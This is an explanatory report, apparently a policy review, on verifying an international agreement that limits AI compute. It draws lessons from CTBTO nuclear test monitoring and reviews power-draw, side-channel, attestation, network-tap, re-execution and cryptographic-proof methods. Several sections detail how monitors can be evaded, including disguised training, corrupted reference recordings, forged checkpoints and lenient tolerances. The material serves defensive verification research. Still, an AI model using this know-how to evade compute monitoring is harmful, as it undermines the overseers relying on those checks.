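The record is good but is a limited test of the system. North Korea announced each explosion and used the same known site, so the network has never had to find a test that a state was trying to hide. Six tests are also a small sample. A system that detected only 61% of such tests would still detect all six about one time in twenty. Better evidence for the detection threshold comes from the many thousands of earthquakes and mine blasts that the network records each year, which show how small a signal each station can detect.

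A dispute in 2026 showed that the network can detect events a hundredth of the threshold size without being able to identify their cause. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reports an American claim that China tested a weapon on 22 June 2020, causing an event of about magnitude 2.75. China denied it. The network had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, according to a CTBTO (2026) statement of 17 February, but Floyd said that this data alone could not establish their cause with confidence. Only a station in Kazakhstan had detected them. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) reports that the Norwegian institute NORSAR estimated their size at 3 to 15 tonnes of TNT. NORSAR could not determine their exact location from one station or rule out small natural earthquakes.

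### What the operators learned

The CTBTO devotes much of its work to maintaining and checking instruments that already function. A sensor can drift out of adjustment without anyone noticing, so the organisation recertifies a station whenever a repair or new equipment significantly changes the station's response. In 2025 it worked on 62 replacement projects that required recertification. It also sends test samples to its laboratories to check whether their measurements are correct.

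Verifiers also need to measure the normal background. Factories that make medical isotopes release xenon, and the amount in the air varies greatly from place to place. The CTBTO ran three mobile xenon detectors in Japan in 2025 to learn how much xenon the air contains when nobody has tested a nuclear bomb. Without such measurements, a verifier can't know how often harmless activity will produce a suspicious reading.

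The automatic lists routinely include false events, which the software creates by combining unrelated signals, and they miss some real ones. Analysts add about a fifth of the events in the final record by hand. They also discard automatic events that fewer than three seismic stations recorded, as Alamneh, Qorbani Chegeni and colleagues describe. Kvaerna et al. (2011) investigated a check based on each station's known sensitivity. An event is probably false if a distant, insensitive station supposedly recorded it but several closer, more sensitive stations did not.

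Member states were slow to accept NET-VISA, a better program that uses machine learning to group signals into events. Its developers presented the idea in 2009, analysts began using it as a supplement in 2018, and the states' technical working group agreed to make it the analysts' starting point only in 2025. An AI agreement would need to adopt better tools faster, because the chips and workloads it covered would change several times in 16 years.

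All member states can receive both the raw data and the Vienna data centre's analysis, and they draw their own conclusions about compliance. A government that distrusts the centre can repeat the analysis itself, which is roughly what NORSAR did with the 2020 events. Not every state has the staff for this, so the CTBTO supplies equipment and training. Since 2022, 17 countries have set up or revived national data centres under one of its programmes.

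The system costs about $130 million a year. Host states pay to run the 120 auxiliary seismic stations, and several developing countries have struggled to keep theirs running. The parties to an AI agreement should pay for the sensors jointly, because a state that had to maintain the meters in its own data centres could let them fail and blame a lack of money.

### Detection probability and false alarms

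Any detector turns a measurement into a score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold that the verifier chooses. Raising the threshold reduces the false-alarm rate, but it also reduces the probability of detecting a violation.

Suppose that innocent readings scatter around a score of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and that readings from a violation scatter in the same way around 3. The verifier could get any of these results:

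| False-alarm rate | Detection probability, one reading | Detection probability, average of four readings |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 75% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 46% | 99.8% |

A verifier who relies on a single sensor reading and wants few false alarms misses half the violations. Averaging four readings mostly removes this trade-off, because it halves the scatter without changing the gap between readings taken during compliance and during a violation. But this works only if the readings err independently, since averaging doesn't reduce an error that all four share.

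If violations are rare, false alarms can outnumber real detections even when the false-alarm rate is low. A single figure for accuracy, the share of all cases that a detector classifies correctly, does not reveal this problem because it depends on how many violations and non-violations the researchers chose to include.

### Why training has a rhythm

Sensors can help distinguish AI training from inference because the two use electricity differently. In each step of a large training run, every chip processes its share of the data and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The chips then exchange their results and update the parameters before the next step begins. They draw a lot of power while they calculate and less while they communicate. Since all of them must wait for the slowest, their power use rises and falls together.

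*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses published measurements for its figures on this cycle. The cycle repeats about once a second. Calculation takes up 55 to 80% of each cycle, and power falls by around 30% during the exchange.

Inference mostly lacks such a cycle. A server that answers users constantly adds new requests and removes finished ones, so its workload changes from step to step. Separate servers also don't need to synchronize with one another. If the power draw of 10,000 chips rises and falls in unison, the building's total power swings 10,000 times as much as one chip's, compared with only about 100 times as much if the chips fluctuate independently, because most of the fluctuations then cancel. The training cycle should therefore be easier to see in a large cluster than in a small one.

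There are exceptions. Servers that run a model over a large batch of stored documents, or that only read users' prompts, may repeat the same operations at regular intervals. Training on a single chip doesn't involve waiting to exchange data with other chips, and Kimpson and colleagues found that the rhythm of one fully loaded chip changed its power by only about 0.4%.

Close-up measurements can pick up other signs of training. The chip's power draw drops briefly in a recognisable way at the end of each training step, because updating the parameters is limited by how fast the chip can move data in and out of memory. Training also takes about three times as much computation per token as inference, because working out the changes to the parameters takes twice as much as running the model forward.

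### Measurements on single chips

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces at ten million readings per second while the chip trained or ran 17 openly available language models or did other work such as scientific computing. They then trained a program to sort the traces into AI training, inference and non-AI work. It was right 97% of the time on models that were not in its training data.

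They then made 680 recordings of training that they had disguised in four ways, and tested the program on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training for three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88% for the hardest one, depending on the model. An extra rule that looks for the parameter update raised this to at least 98%. But Gargiulo and Kulp added the rule in response to this disguise, so the higher figure is weaker evidence of how well the program would detect disguises that nobody has tried yet. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69%. All the results come from a single chip.

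The probe's main advantage is that it belongs to the verifier. Chips already measure their own power, temperature and activity, but the operator controls the software that reports those values. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested what a verifier could learn from these built-in measurements if they could be trusted. They took nine readings a second from nine types of Nvidia chip, over 1,404 runs, and separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. A program that had learned from eight types of chip also worked on the ninth, with accuracy above 99% on undisguised work.

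Rahman and Tajdari ran the broadest test of disguises so far. Over five rounds, they invented ways to hide training and then improved the detector, ending with 20 families of disguise. The detector caught 98 to 100% of disguised training spread over several chips, even when the method was new to it. In the last round, they gave the evader full knowledge of an earlier version of the detector. Detection fell to between 43 and 87% for unfamiliar disguises from that round.

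A cloud company could use these counters to monitor its customers today, because it controls the machines they rent. An international verifier monitoring the company itself would need chips that prevent the company from tampering with the readings. Rahman and Tajdari specify tamper-proof counters, signed transmission, and proof that nobody has replaced the monitoring software, and their detection rates assume that all three are in place.

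The results also show that a detector with 98% accuracy can raise mostly false alarms when secret training is rare. The detector caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. If a verifier applied it once to each of 100,000 chips, 100 of which were secretly used for training, it would flag about 99 of those 100 and about 3,057 of the others. About 97% of the alarms would be false.

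A verifier also could not share current readings as freely as the CTBTO shares seismic data. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals of this kind to recover the structure and parameters of neural networks. A state would reasonably worry that its rivals could do the same with traces from its best laboratory.

### A meter outside the building

A meter on the cable that feeds a whole facility provides less information but is easier to install. Kimpson and colleagues ask whether it could still detect the regular pattern that training produces in power draw. They had no measurements from a large cluster, so they simulated the power draw of a data centre in which one job takes 90% of the AI power and smaller jobs take the rest. The large job is training in half the simulations and inference in the other half.

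Searching for a fixed rhythm does not work well, because the pace of real training drifts as chips heat up or network links slow down. A standard test caught 98% of the training runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% when the pace wandered moderately. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from sonar and from the search for gravitational waves. It divides a five-minute recording into overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures how strongly each frequency stands out in each frame. It then looks for the best path through the frames:

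score = (sum of the strengths along the path − penalty for each change of frequency) ÷ number of frames

A path that follows a drifting rhythm has high strengths and small penalties. Random fluctuations produce no such path, because their strongest frequency jumps from frame to frame. With the threshold set at a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute recording, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs at every level of drift. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages over no more than half a second. An ordinary billing meter is too slow, since it reports only every 15 minutes or every hour.

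A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a false-alarm rate of 1% means about three false alarms per site per day. To judge a whole day, Kimpson and colleagues combine its five-minute recordings. For each recording, they calculate p, the probability that innocent power use would score at least as high, and multiply a running total by 1/(2√p). A recording with p = 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, and one with p = 0.5 multiplies it by about 0.7. The alarm sounds if the total reaches 1,000. When power use is innocent, the factor averages 1, so the total does not tend to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 1,000 is at most one in 1,000, however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated innocent days, the alarm sounded three times.

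Only one of eight kinds of disguise hid many runs. In its strongest form, it concealed up to 73% of the five-minute recordings, but the combined test still caught 44% of these runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. More time would not help much with the remaining runs. Of the 26 runs out of 200 that were still undetected after a day, 25 gave such weak evidence that the total would not be expected to grow with further monitoring.

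In an experiment with a very small language model, that disguise increased the computing needed to reach the same result by 93%. Nobody has tested this on a frontier model, but if the same held, a hidden run that would otherwise need 10²⁵ FLOP would need nearly twice that, which would be harder to conceal in the compute accounts.

It is unclear how well these numbers would hold in a real data centre. Kimpson and colleagues based the training half of the simulation on published measurements, but they constructed the inference half themselves and have not checked it against real traces. Batch jobs, or the power controllers built into the chips, could produce a rhythm that looks like training. Equipment that smooths a facility's power demand to help the electricity grid would weaken the rhythm of real training, and the verifier would then need a meter closer to the chips. The method also assumes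 that the site is forbidden from doing any large training. If some training is allowed, the rhythm alone doesn't show whether a run is too big.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by the same three researchers, derives an upper limit on how much hidden computation of any kind could have taken place, given a record of power use. The limit is loose if the operator is trying to cheat, but it becomes much tighter when the verifier can rerun the declared work and measure how much power it actually needs.

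### Comparing the chip with its declaration

Every method so far has to recognise training, so an operator can respond by disguising training as other work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead checks whether a chip is doing the work its operator declared. The verifier records the chip's current during the declared work, and a program later raises an alarm if the current differs from that recording. The program needs no examples of training or of disguises. Hiding work becomes harder because the hidden work must now resemble the specific work declared.

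Kimpson tested this on one H200 with a model of 168 million parameters, hundreds or thousands of times smaller than a frontier model. He made 23.4 hours of recordings. The declared activities were answering prompts, reading prompts and sitting idle. On the test day he hid 188 complete episodes of training, from 5 seconds to 4 minutes long, among periods of declared inference. The program detected all 188, typically within three seconds. If the episodes were independent, detecting all of them would imply a detection probability of at least 98%. But they all used the same form of concealment, and the simulated operator never adapted to the detector.

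It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Unlike chips in a busy data centre, the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours, and the alarm came during an idle period. The chip ran inference for only 28 minutes, without an alarm. That is too short to rule out a rate as high as 6.3 false alarms an hour during inference, which would be most of the work a real operator declares.

The weak point is the reference recording, which the verifier has to make on the operator's own chip. If the recording leaves out some declared work, the failure is obvious. Without a recording of the idle chip, for example, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time. Other faults in the reference produce no warning. In one test, the verifier's two sets of reference recordings did not cover the same kinds of work, a mistake that honest inspectors could make. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and,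 like a working monitor, raised no alarm during declared work. Training that an operator hid in the reference had a similar effect.

Kimpson's remedy is to run known training on the chip from time to time and check whether the monitor flags it, much as the CTBTO sends its laboratories test samples. The working monitor flagged all of this training, while the faulty one flagged 0.17%. But one corrupted monitor still flagged the obvious training in the test and missed training that was better hidden, so the test training has to be as hard to detect as a cheater's would be. References also go out of date. A monitor using one that Kimpson recorded in about four minutes on a single day flagged 29% of the same inference work on other days.

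An alarm from this monitor shows only that the chip did something its owner had not declared, which might be a scientific calculation or an unannounced software change. Kimpson compares the alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which inspectors must explain but which is not yet evidence of a violation.

### From one chip to 100,000

Kimpson's chip produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours. If each chip in a cluster of 100,000 behaved the same way and the verifier followed up every alarm separately, it would face more than 11,000 false alarms an hour (100,000 ÷ 8.8). This calculation naively extrapolates from a single alarm on a mostly idle chip. The true figure could be much lower or, at the upper limit for inference, as high as 630,000 an hour, but either way no inspectorate could investigate the alarms one by one.

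If the verifier's staff could examine ten cases a day at such a site, the system would have to raise at most one false alarm per 240,000 chip-hours, about 27,000 times fewer than in the experiment. This reduction is more feasible than it seems, because the detector is far more sensitive than an agreement would need. An H200 can perform at most about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations in five seconds, and a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP is two billion times larger. A verifier can therefore ignore brief events on single chips and look for patterns that only a large run would produce.

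The most obvious pattern is many simultaneous alarms. If each false alarm lasted ten seconds, about 32 of the 100,000 chips would be in false alarm at any moment, and if the errors were independent, the number would almost never exceed 60. The verifier could wait to investigate until more than 100 chips were in alarm together. A hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP over 90 days would occupy about 3,200 chips. About 1,500 of them would be in alarm at once even if each had only a 48% chance of being in alarm, the low end of Gargiulo and Kulp's range for their hardest disguise.

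It is doubtful that chips raise false alarms independently, because a software update, a new model or a heatwave can change the behaviour of every chip in a building at once. Kimpson's monitor flagged 0.1% of the readings from the idle chip on one day and 9% on the next, although nothing forbidden was running. If all 100,000 chips shifted like that together, 9,000 of them would look suspicious at once, more than in the hidden run. The CTBTO's rule that three stations must record an event works because stations on different continents rarely make the same mistake, whereas chips in one hall running the same software may do so quite often.

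Combining different sensors would help to the extent that they fail for different reasons. If two independent detectors each raise a false alarm in 1% of cases, both will do so in only one case in 10,000. Seismic and xenon measurements are nearly independent, since an earthquake releases no fission products and an isotope factory doesn't shake the ground. The AI sensors in these studies are less independent. A current probe, a building meter and one of the most useful on-chip counters all measure electricity, so a change in the software will probably disturb all three. Network taps would add a different kind of evidence, because they don't measure electricity.

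The remaining alarms need a quick and mostly automatic follow-up. The operator could first explain the alarm from its logs, for example by pointing to a software update announced in advance. The verifier could check the explanation against data from the other sensors, then ask to rerun part of the declared job, and send inspectors only if the rerun did not resolve the alarm. Speed matters because a forbidden run on all 100,000 chips could be over within days. The CTBTO, by contrast, can wait weeks for xenon to drift to a station because the explosion has already happened.

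Before relying on such a system, the parties would want to measure its false-alarm rate in practice. To show with 95% confidence that it raises no more than one false alarm a week on a cluster of 100,000 chips, a verifier would have to observe about 50 million chip-hours of honest work without any alarm. That would take three weeks at a single site of that size, and all parties would have to trust the operator not to cheat during the test.

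## Checking that the declared computation is the one that ran

Sensors can show that a cluster is training a model, but they reveal little about which model or what data it is using. That matters if an agreement bans certain biological data from training, or lets companies serve only models that have passed a safety test. The verifier then has to confirm which model, data and code the chips used, and the developer will not want to hand any of them over. The parameters of a frontier model can cost billions of dollars to produce, yet a thief could carry them on a few hard drives. Each side will also suspect the other of rigging the checking equipment.

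### Equipment that rivals can both trust

Nuclear inspectors have worked on this problem for decades. The IAEA sometimes shares a camera or a radiation detector with a plant's operator or a regional inspectorate. Before it relies on the readings, it authenticates the equipment, which means making sure that the data come from the right instrument and that nobody has altered them. Like the CTBTO, the IAEA requires digital signatures. Its experts also look for weaknesses in the design and test detectors with radioactive sources of known strength.

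Inspectors use seals to detect whether anyone has opened equipment or containers between visits, though a seal would not keep a determined person out. One common type is a metal cap that closes over a loop of wire. Inspectors record the random scratches inside the cap before they issue it and compare them when it comes back, so an intruder would have to forge the scratches too. Another type uses a bundle of optical fibres, some of which the inspector cuts at random when closing the seal. Light shining through the remaining fibres makes a pattern that is very hard to reproduce.

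Warheads are harder to check because the measurement itself is secret. A detailed radiation spectrum would confirm that a container holds weapons plutonium, but it would also reveal something about the weapon's design. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a solution called an information barrier, as part of the Trilateral Initiative. The detector and a simple computer sit in a sealed case. The computer checks whether the object contains plutonium, whether the plutonium is weapons-grade, and whether its mass exceeds an agreed minimum. It switches on a green or red lamp for each check, and no other information leaves the case. The three parties never put the system into service, though several laboratories have built working information barriers.

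The host of such an inspection worries that the case will leak secrets, while the inspector worries that the lamp will turn green whatever is inside. One remedy is to build ten identical units. The inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes five others home to dismantle. If the host had rigged one unit, the inspector would have a one-in-ten chance of using it and a one-in-two chance of dismantling it. The unit that measured the warhead stays with the host, since it might still contain secrets.

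An AI verifier needs the same assurances, but chips are harder to check than plutonium, which emits the same radiation whoever owns it. Software determines what a chip reports. The equipment behind the barrier would also have to be much more powerful, because checking a frontier model's computation can mean running the model again.

### Attestation by the chip

Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about the software it is running. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key and certifies the matching public key. When the chip starts, it computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of each piece of software before running it. Any change to a file changes its hash, and nobody can recover a complicated file from its hash alone. The verifier sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs together with the hashes so that its owner can't replay an old answer. The verifier then compares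 the hashes with those of software that both sides have approved.

Besides passing attestation, the basic software would have to log hashes of the model, data and code that each job loads, so that the verifier could later compare them with the declaration. Such a system costs little to run. Baker and colleagues say that cybersecurity has already made some of the necessary features common, and they think on-chip methods could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any layer. Companies also have their own reasons to develop these methods. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents related tools as a way to protect its model weights and its users' data.

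The verifier has to trust the company that designed the chip, the factory that made it, and whoever holds the signing keys. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation only moves trust from the AI provider to the chip vendor, and that existing schemes depend on particular processors and don't extend to Google's or Amazon's own AI chips. The first objection is stronger for a treaty, because China would be relying on keys from an American company and the United States on keys from Chinese chipmakers.

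Inspecting the chips would not be enough to verify the computation. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary who alters a chip during design or manufacture. Software updates cannot repair such alterations. Baker and colleagues list two related problems as unsolved: how to check that a scanned chip matches its published design, and how to tell what a job does when its author has tried to obscure it.

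Some proposals would have the chip count its own operations as well. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares three designs. One scatters up to 10,000 small security blocks over the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would take up less than 1% of an H100. Another puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip to supervise everything that goes in and out. The cheapest reuses the performance counters that chips already have, but manufacturers built these to find software faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest of the three against an adversary.

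### Network taps

Network taps, which copy data in transit, are separate devices, so verifiers could add them to existing chips that they don't trust. Cankaya and colleagues published a design in June 2026 for a "Secure Gateway Device" that sits between a data centre's chips and the outside world. It would work as follows:

1. Physical monitoring of the site ensures that every data connection to the outside runs through the device.
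2. The device rewrites the parts of each message header that network standards leave open, and it evens out the timing, so that the developer cannot use either to smuggle out data.
3. It computes a hash of the message's contents and sends the hash to the verifier. The developer stores the contents.
4. The verifier later picks hashes at random. The developer sends the matching contents to a secure facility, which checks them against the hashes and repeats the computation.

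The design contains no processor that both sides have to trust. A passive optical splitter on the cable that carries hashes to the verifier diverts some of the light to the developer, who can therefore see everything the verifier receives. Another optical part prevents the developer from sending light back and interfering. The device also needs random numbers that neither side controls, which it gets from a "coin flip". In the usual form of this protocol, each side picks a secret number and publishes the number's hash. Both sides then reveal their numbers, and the device combines them. Neither side can change its number after seeing the other's, because the hash would no longer match.

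Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months, with comparatively little spent on parts. A full system would serve data centres with about 100,000 chips and handle millions of messages a second. The developer would also have to store the traffic for as long as the agreement required. Checking the records would be cheaper. If the developer has misreported 0.1% of them, checking 3,200 at random gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

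The device is meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving the data centre, not to prevent the work itself. How well it does this depends on how large the results are. Suppose a developer could still hide 1,000 bytes a second in permitted traffic. Smuggling out a model with 500 billion parameters, at one byte each, would take about 16 years. But that rate is also enough for more than 150 words of English a second, so the written answers of an undeclared model could leave quite easily.

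Taps on the cables between the chips would provide more direct evidence, because they would record parts of the computation itself. Baker and colleagues warn that the strongest versions would require redesigning the hardware next to the chips. They also list analyzing the recorded traffic as an open problem, since nobody has shown how to use it to prove that a cluster ran the declared workload and nothing else.

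### Re-running part of the work

A tap or a log gives the verifier hashes, but somebody still has to check that the computation behind them took place. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do this for training in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). The chips' built-in software would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model held in the chips' memory. The developer would keep enough records of each training run to show inspectors how every fingerprint was produced. Shavit also wanted states to track chip sales, so that nobody could train on chips that inspectors didn't know about.

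The records include checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model and everything else the software needs to resume training. Each segment of the run goes from one checkpoint to the next. The developer gives the verifier hashes of the checkpoints, data and code as the run proceeds. The verifier chooses segments at random only after the hashes are fixed, because otherwise the developer could prepare honest records for just those segments. A secure cluster then loads the first checkpoint of each chosen segment, repeats the training steps with the declared data and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

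If a fraction f of the segments is false and the verifier re-runs n of them at random, the chance of picking at least one false segment is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

For f = 1% and n = 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The table shows how the result changes for a run with very many segments.

| Share of segments that are false | Chance of catching at least one with 300 re-runs | Re-runs needed for a 95% chance |
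|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 29,956 |

The formula holds only if re-running a false segment always exposes it. If re-running exposes it only half the time, the chance of detection for f = 1% and n = 300 falls to 78%.

Re-running only a sample of the training segments reduces the computation needed for verification. If the developer divides a run of 10²⁶ FLOP into 30,000 segments, re-running 300 of them takes 1% of the original computation, or 10²⁴ FLOP. About 320 H100s could do that in 90 days. Storing the checkpoints is a bigger burden. At a typical 14 bytes per parameter, each checkpoint of a 500-billion-parameter model takes up 7 terabytes, so 30,000 take up 210 petabytes. Saving a tenth as many checkpoints would reduce this to 21 petabytes, but the segments would be ten times as long, and re-running 300 of them would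 take 10% of the original computation.

This method would almost certainly catch a developer who fabricated a tenth of a training run to hide another job. But a developer who used prohibited data in one of the 30,000 segments, and falsified its record, would have a 99% chance of escaping. Verifying an agreement about data therefore requires another test. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed one in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). Models temporarily fit the data they were just trained on more closely than other data, so a verifier can use a checkpoint to test whether a particular item was part of recent training.

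Researchers have also shown that a dishonest developer can sometimes forge records that pass a partial re-run, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such forgeries among the main open problems. Another is where to do the re-runs, because the cluster would have to hold the developer's most valuable secrets while producing results that the verifier can trust. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a design on MIRI's website, would put the chips for re-execution in facilities with no outside network connection. Small, simple devices would do the hashing, compare the results and control what information leaves. This design is similar to a nuclear information barrier, and the parties would need to examine only the simple devices in great detail.

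### Why an honest re-run may not match

Comparing two checkpoints is harder because repeating the same computation on AI chips often gives a different result. Floating-point numbers have a limited number of digits, so the chip rounds after each addition, and the order of the additions affects the total. If a chip kept three digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 would give 1.00 after rounding, and adding another 0.004 would give 1.00 again. If the chip added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.008, and the total would round to 1.01.

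A real chip keeps more digits but adds up thousands of numbers at a time. The order in which it adds them can depend on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chip is handling at once. When a model writes text, a tiny difference in the result can change which word it picks. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) points out that one changed word alters everything the model writes afterwards. In training, the differences carry over from one step to the next and can grow.

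The sampling test is weaker if honestly reported segments sometimes fail to match when re-run. If 1% of them failed, re-running 300 segments from an honest training run would produce three failures on average. A run in which 1% of the segments were false and the rest matched perfectly would produce the same average, so the verifier could not distinguish the two cases by counting failures.

The verifier can instead accept results that are close enough, but a cheat could exploit the tolerance for rounding errors. Shorter segments reduce the problem because the differences have less time to grow. A better remedy is to make the computation repeatable. Some developers already train with software that fixes the order of operations, and they report only a small slowdown. Repeatability across different types of chip is harder. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*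 (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh had the developer train at higher precision, round the intermediate results and record the rounding decisions that might go either way. A verifier with another type of Nvidia chip could then reproduce the training exactly. They showed this with models far below frontier scale.

### Cryptographic proof

A cryptographic proof would let the verifier check a computation without repeating it or seeing the model. The developer first publishes a commitment, a kind of hash that fixes the model's parameters, then runs the model and records the intermediate values. Proof software turns the rules of the computation into equations between polynomials, which hold only if every step was correct. Two different polynomials of degree d can have the same value at no more than d points, so the verifier can compare the two sides of each equation at a random point instead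 of everywhere.

In a number system with 2¹²⁴ elements, about the size Solberg uses for many of these tests, two different polynomials of degree one billion have less than a one in 10²⁸ chance of agreeing at a random point. A zero-knowledge proof adds random masking so that the verifier learns nothing else about the hidden values. The verifier has to trust the mathematics and the checking software, but not the developer's chips.

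Anthropic published the largest demonstration so far, FlashProve, on 2 November 2026 and described it in a research post, *Progress on provable inference for large language models*, and a longer technical paper. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built the system with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an openly available model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. The model is a mixture of experts, meaning that it uses only some of its parameters, about 17 billion, for each token.

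Preparing the commitment takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. One H100 then proves about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checks it in 17 seconds using 24 threads, or 21 seconds using one. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports Anthropic's comparison with an earlier system, VerInf, which took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model. At its average speed, FlashProve proves 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds.

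The proof still takes much more computing than the reply. Per GPU, the overhead was about 72 times across all runs and about 94 times at the heaviest load. Anthropic measured this against the time vLLM, a widely used program for running models, needs to read the same text as a prompt. Reading a prompt usually takes less GPU time per token than writing a reply, so the overhead would probably be lower if measured against writing.

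This overhead makes it impractical to prove every request, but a developer could still prove a random sample. If the developer had committed to all its traffic in advance, for example through a gateway device, a verifier could demand proofs for 300 randomly chosen requests and have a 95% chance of finding a violation that affected 1% of all requests. At 110 tokens per second, proving 300 requests of 1,024 tokens each would take one H100 about 47 minutes.

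### What FlashProve does not prove

FlashProve covers an integer version of the model, which uses tables and whole numbers instead of floating-point arithmetic. Companies serve the floating-point version. According to Solberg, the integer model's top-ranked next token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If the differences were independent, even the lower rate would mean that fewer than one in 1,000 replies of 100 tokens matched completely. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point software matched the integer model's top-ranked token at every position. An honest provider would therefore have to serve the integer version or accept a looser test.

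By default, each proof covers only the token that follows the text in the window. An optional setting covers every token of a reply, but it allows deviations from the model's first choice, and how much it proves depends on the limits the user sets. Solberg adds that FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, which most chatbots use to vary their answers, and that a reply somebody has cut short passes as a shorter reply.

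FlashProve works only with mixture-of-experts models and handles at most 1,024 tokens, far fewer than many real conversations contain. It hides the model's parameters but not its architecture, and Anthropic warns that the time needed to produce a proof could leak information about the parameters. Anthropic used the proof assistant Lean to verify the protocol and a slow program for checking proofs, but not the fast program meant for daily use. The two programs agreed on every test proof. Users must get the model's commitment from someone they trust, because a provider could otherwise commit to the wrong model and prove that it ran that one.

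The main limit for an international agreement is that the proof covers only one reply. It doesn't show what else the chips did, so it helps with checking declared work (subgoal 1.A) but not with finding undeclared work on known clusters (2.A). FlashProve also proves nothing about how the developer trained the model. If the overhead were the same for training, which is only a rough guess, proving every step of a 90-day run would occupy the same cluster for about 18 years. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* accordingly treats zero-knowledge proofs as a tentative backup, in case they mature enough to replace re-execution in isolated facilities.

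Two other systems from November address some of these gaps but have their own weaknesses. Solberg's Sable proves the computation of a whole reply, including the random sampling and where the reply stops, for texts of up to 16,384 tokens. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the integer version of the model and costs about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. But the largest models tested have only about 32 billion parameters, and the proofs are not zero-knowledge. An observer could reconstruct the model from about 20,000 proofs, so Solberg recommends the system only for models whose parameters are already public. The integer version is also less accurate than the original; for one model, the two versions had the same most likely token at 86.3% of positions.

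Song's FlashProve-Next checks the floating-point computation that the provider actually ran. To limit the work involved, it tests a random sample of blocks and accepts differences small enough to be rounding errors. At the default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation for every reply and still pass. Song chose these settings to catch commercial cheating, such as switching to a cheaper model, which affects most of the computation at once. They would be far too lenient for a treaty. Reducing the tolerated share from 50% to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the work of producing the proof by about 6.6. Full proofs have so far been produced only for models with a few billion parameters at most.

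### How ready the methods are

The methods differ mainly in whom they require the verifier to trust.

| Method | What the verifier must trust | Main cost | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The chip's designer, factory and key holders | Low for suitable chips; others need replacing | In use for cybersecurity; insecure against a determined state |
| Network taps | Physical control of the site and the verifier's own monitoring equipment | Installing the devices and storing all traffic | Detailed design for a gateway; no solved method for traffic between chips |
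| Re-execution | A secure cluster and records fixed in advance | Around 1% of the training computation in the example, plus storage | Shown on small models; forgeries and exact matching remain problems |
| Cryptographic proof | The mathematics, the checking software and the source of the commitment | 72 to 94 times prompt processing for FlashProve | Prototype for replies; nothing comparable for frontier training |

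Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms as "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires R&D" or "speculative". Records that cloud companies already keep for billing are "currently deployable", while on-chip metering "requires R&D" because nobody has shown a working prototype. Ansari concludes that treaties most need metering, cryptographic proof of training and enforcement features built into chips, and that these are among the least mature mechanisms. By one estimate in the paper, chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms and another four years to get them into enough data centres. If the work began in early 2027, the mechanisms would be in wide use between mid-2032 and early 2035.

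Baker and colleagues list unsolved problems instead of using a scale, and they assume that a state will attack whatever researchers build. They therefore include secure startup and attestation, although both are commonplace. These features work against ordinary hackers, but a state that owns the chips can open them, study them for years and perhaps influence the factory. Ansari also distinguishes commercial from state adversaries but sets a lower standard than absolute security, requiring only that verification hardware show evidence of tampering, as an IAEA seal does. That seems reasonable for hardware that inspectors check often, but it would be less useful for a chip that could finish a forbidden job and leak the results before anyone looked at the seal.

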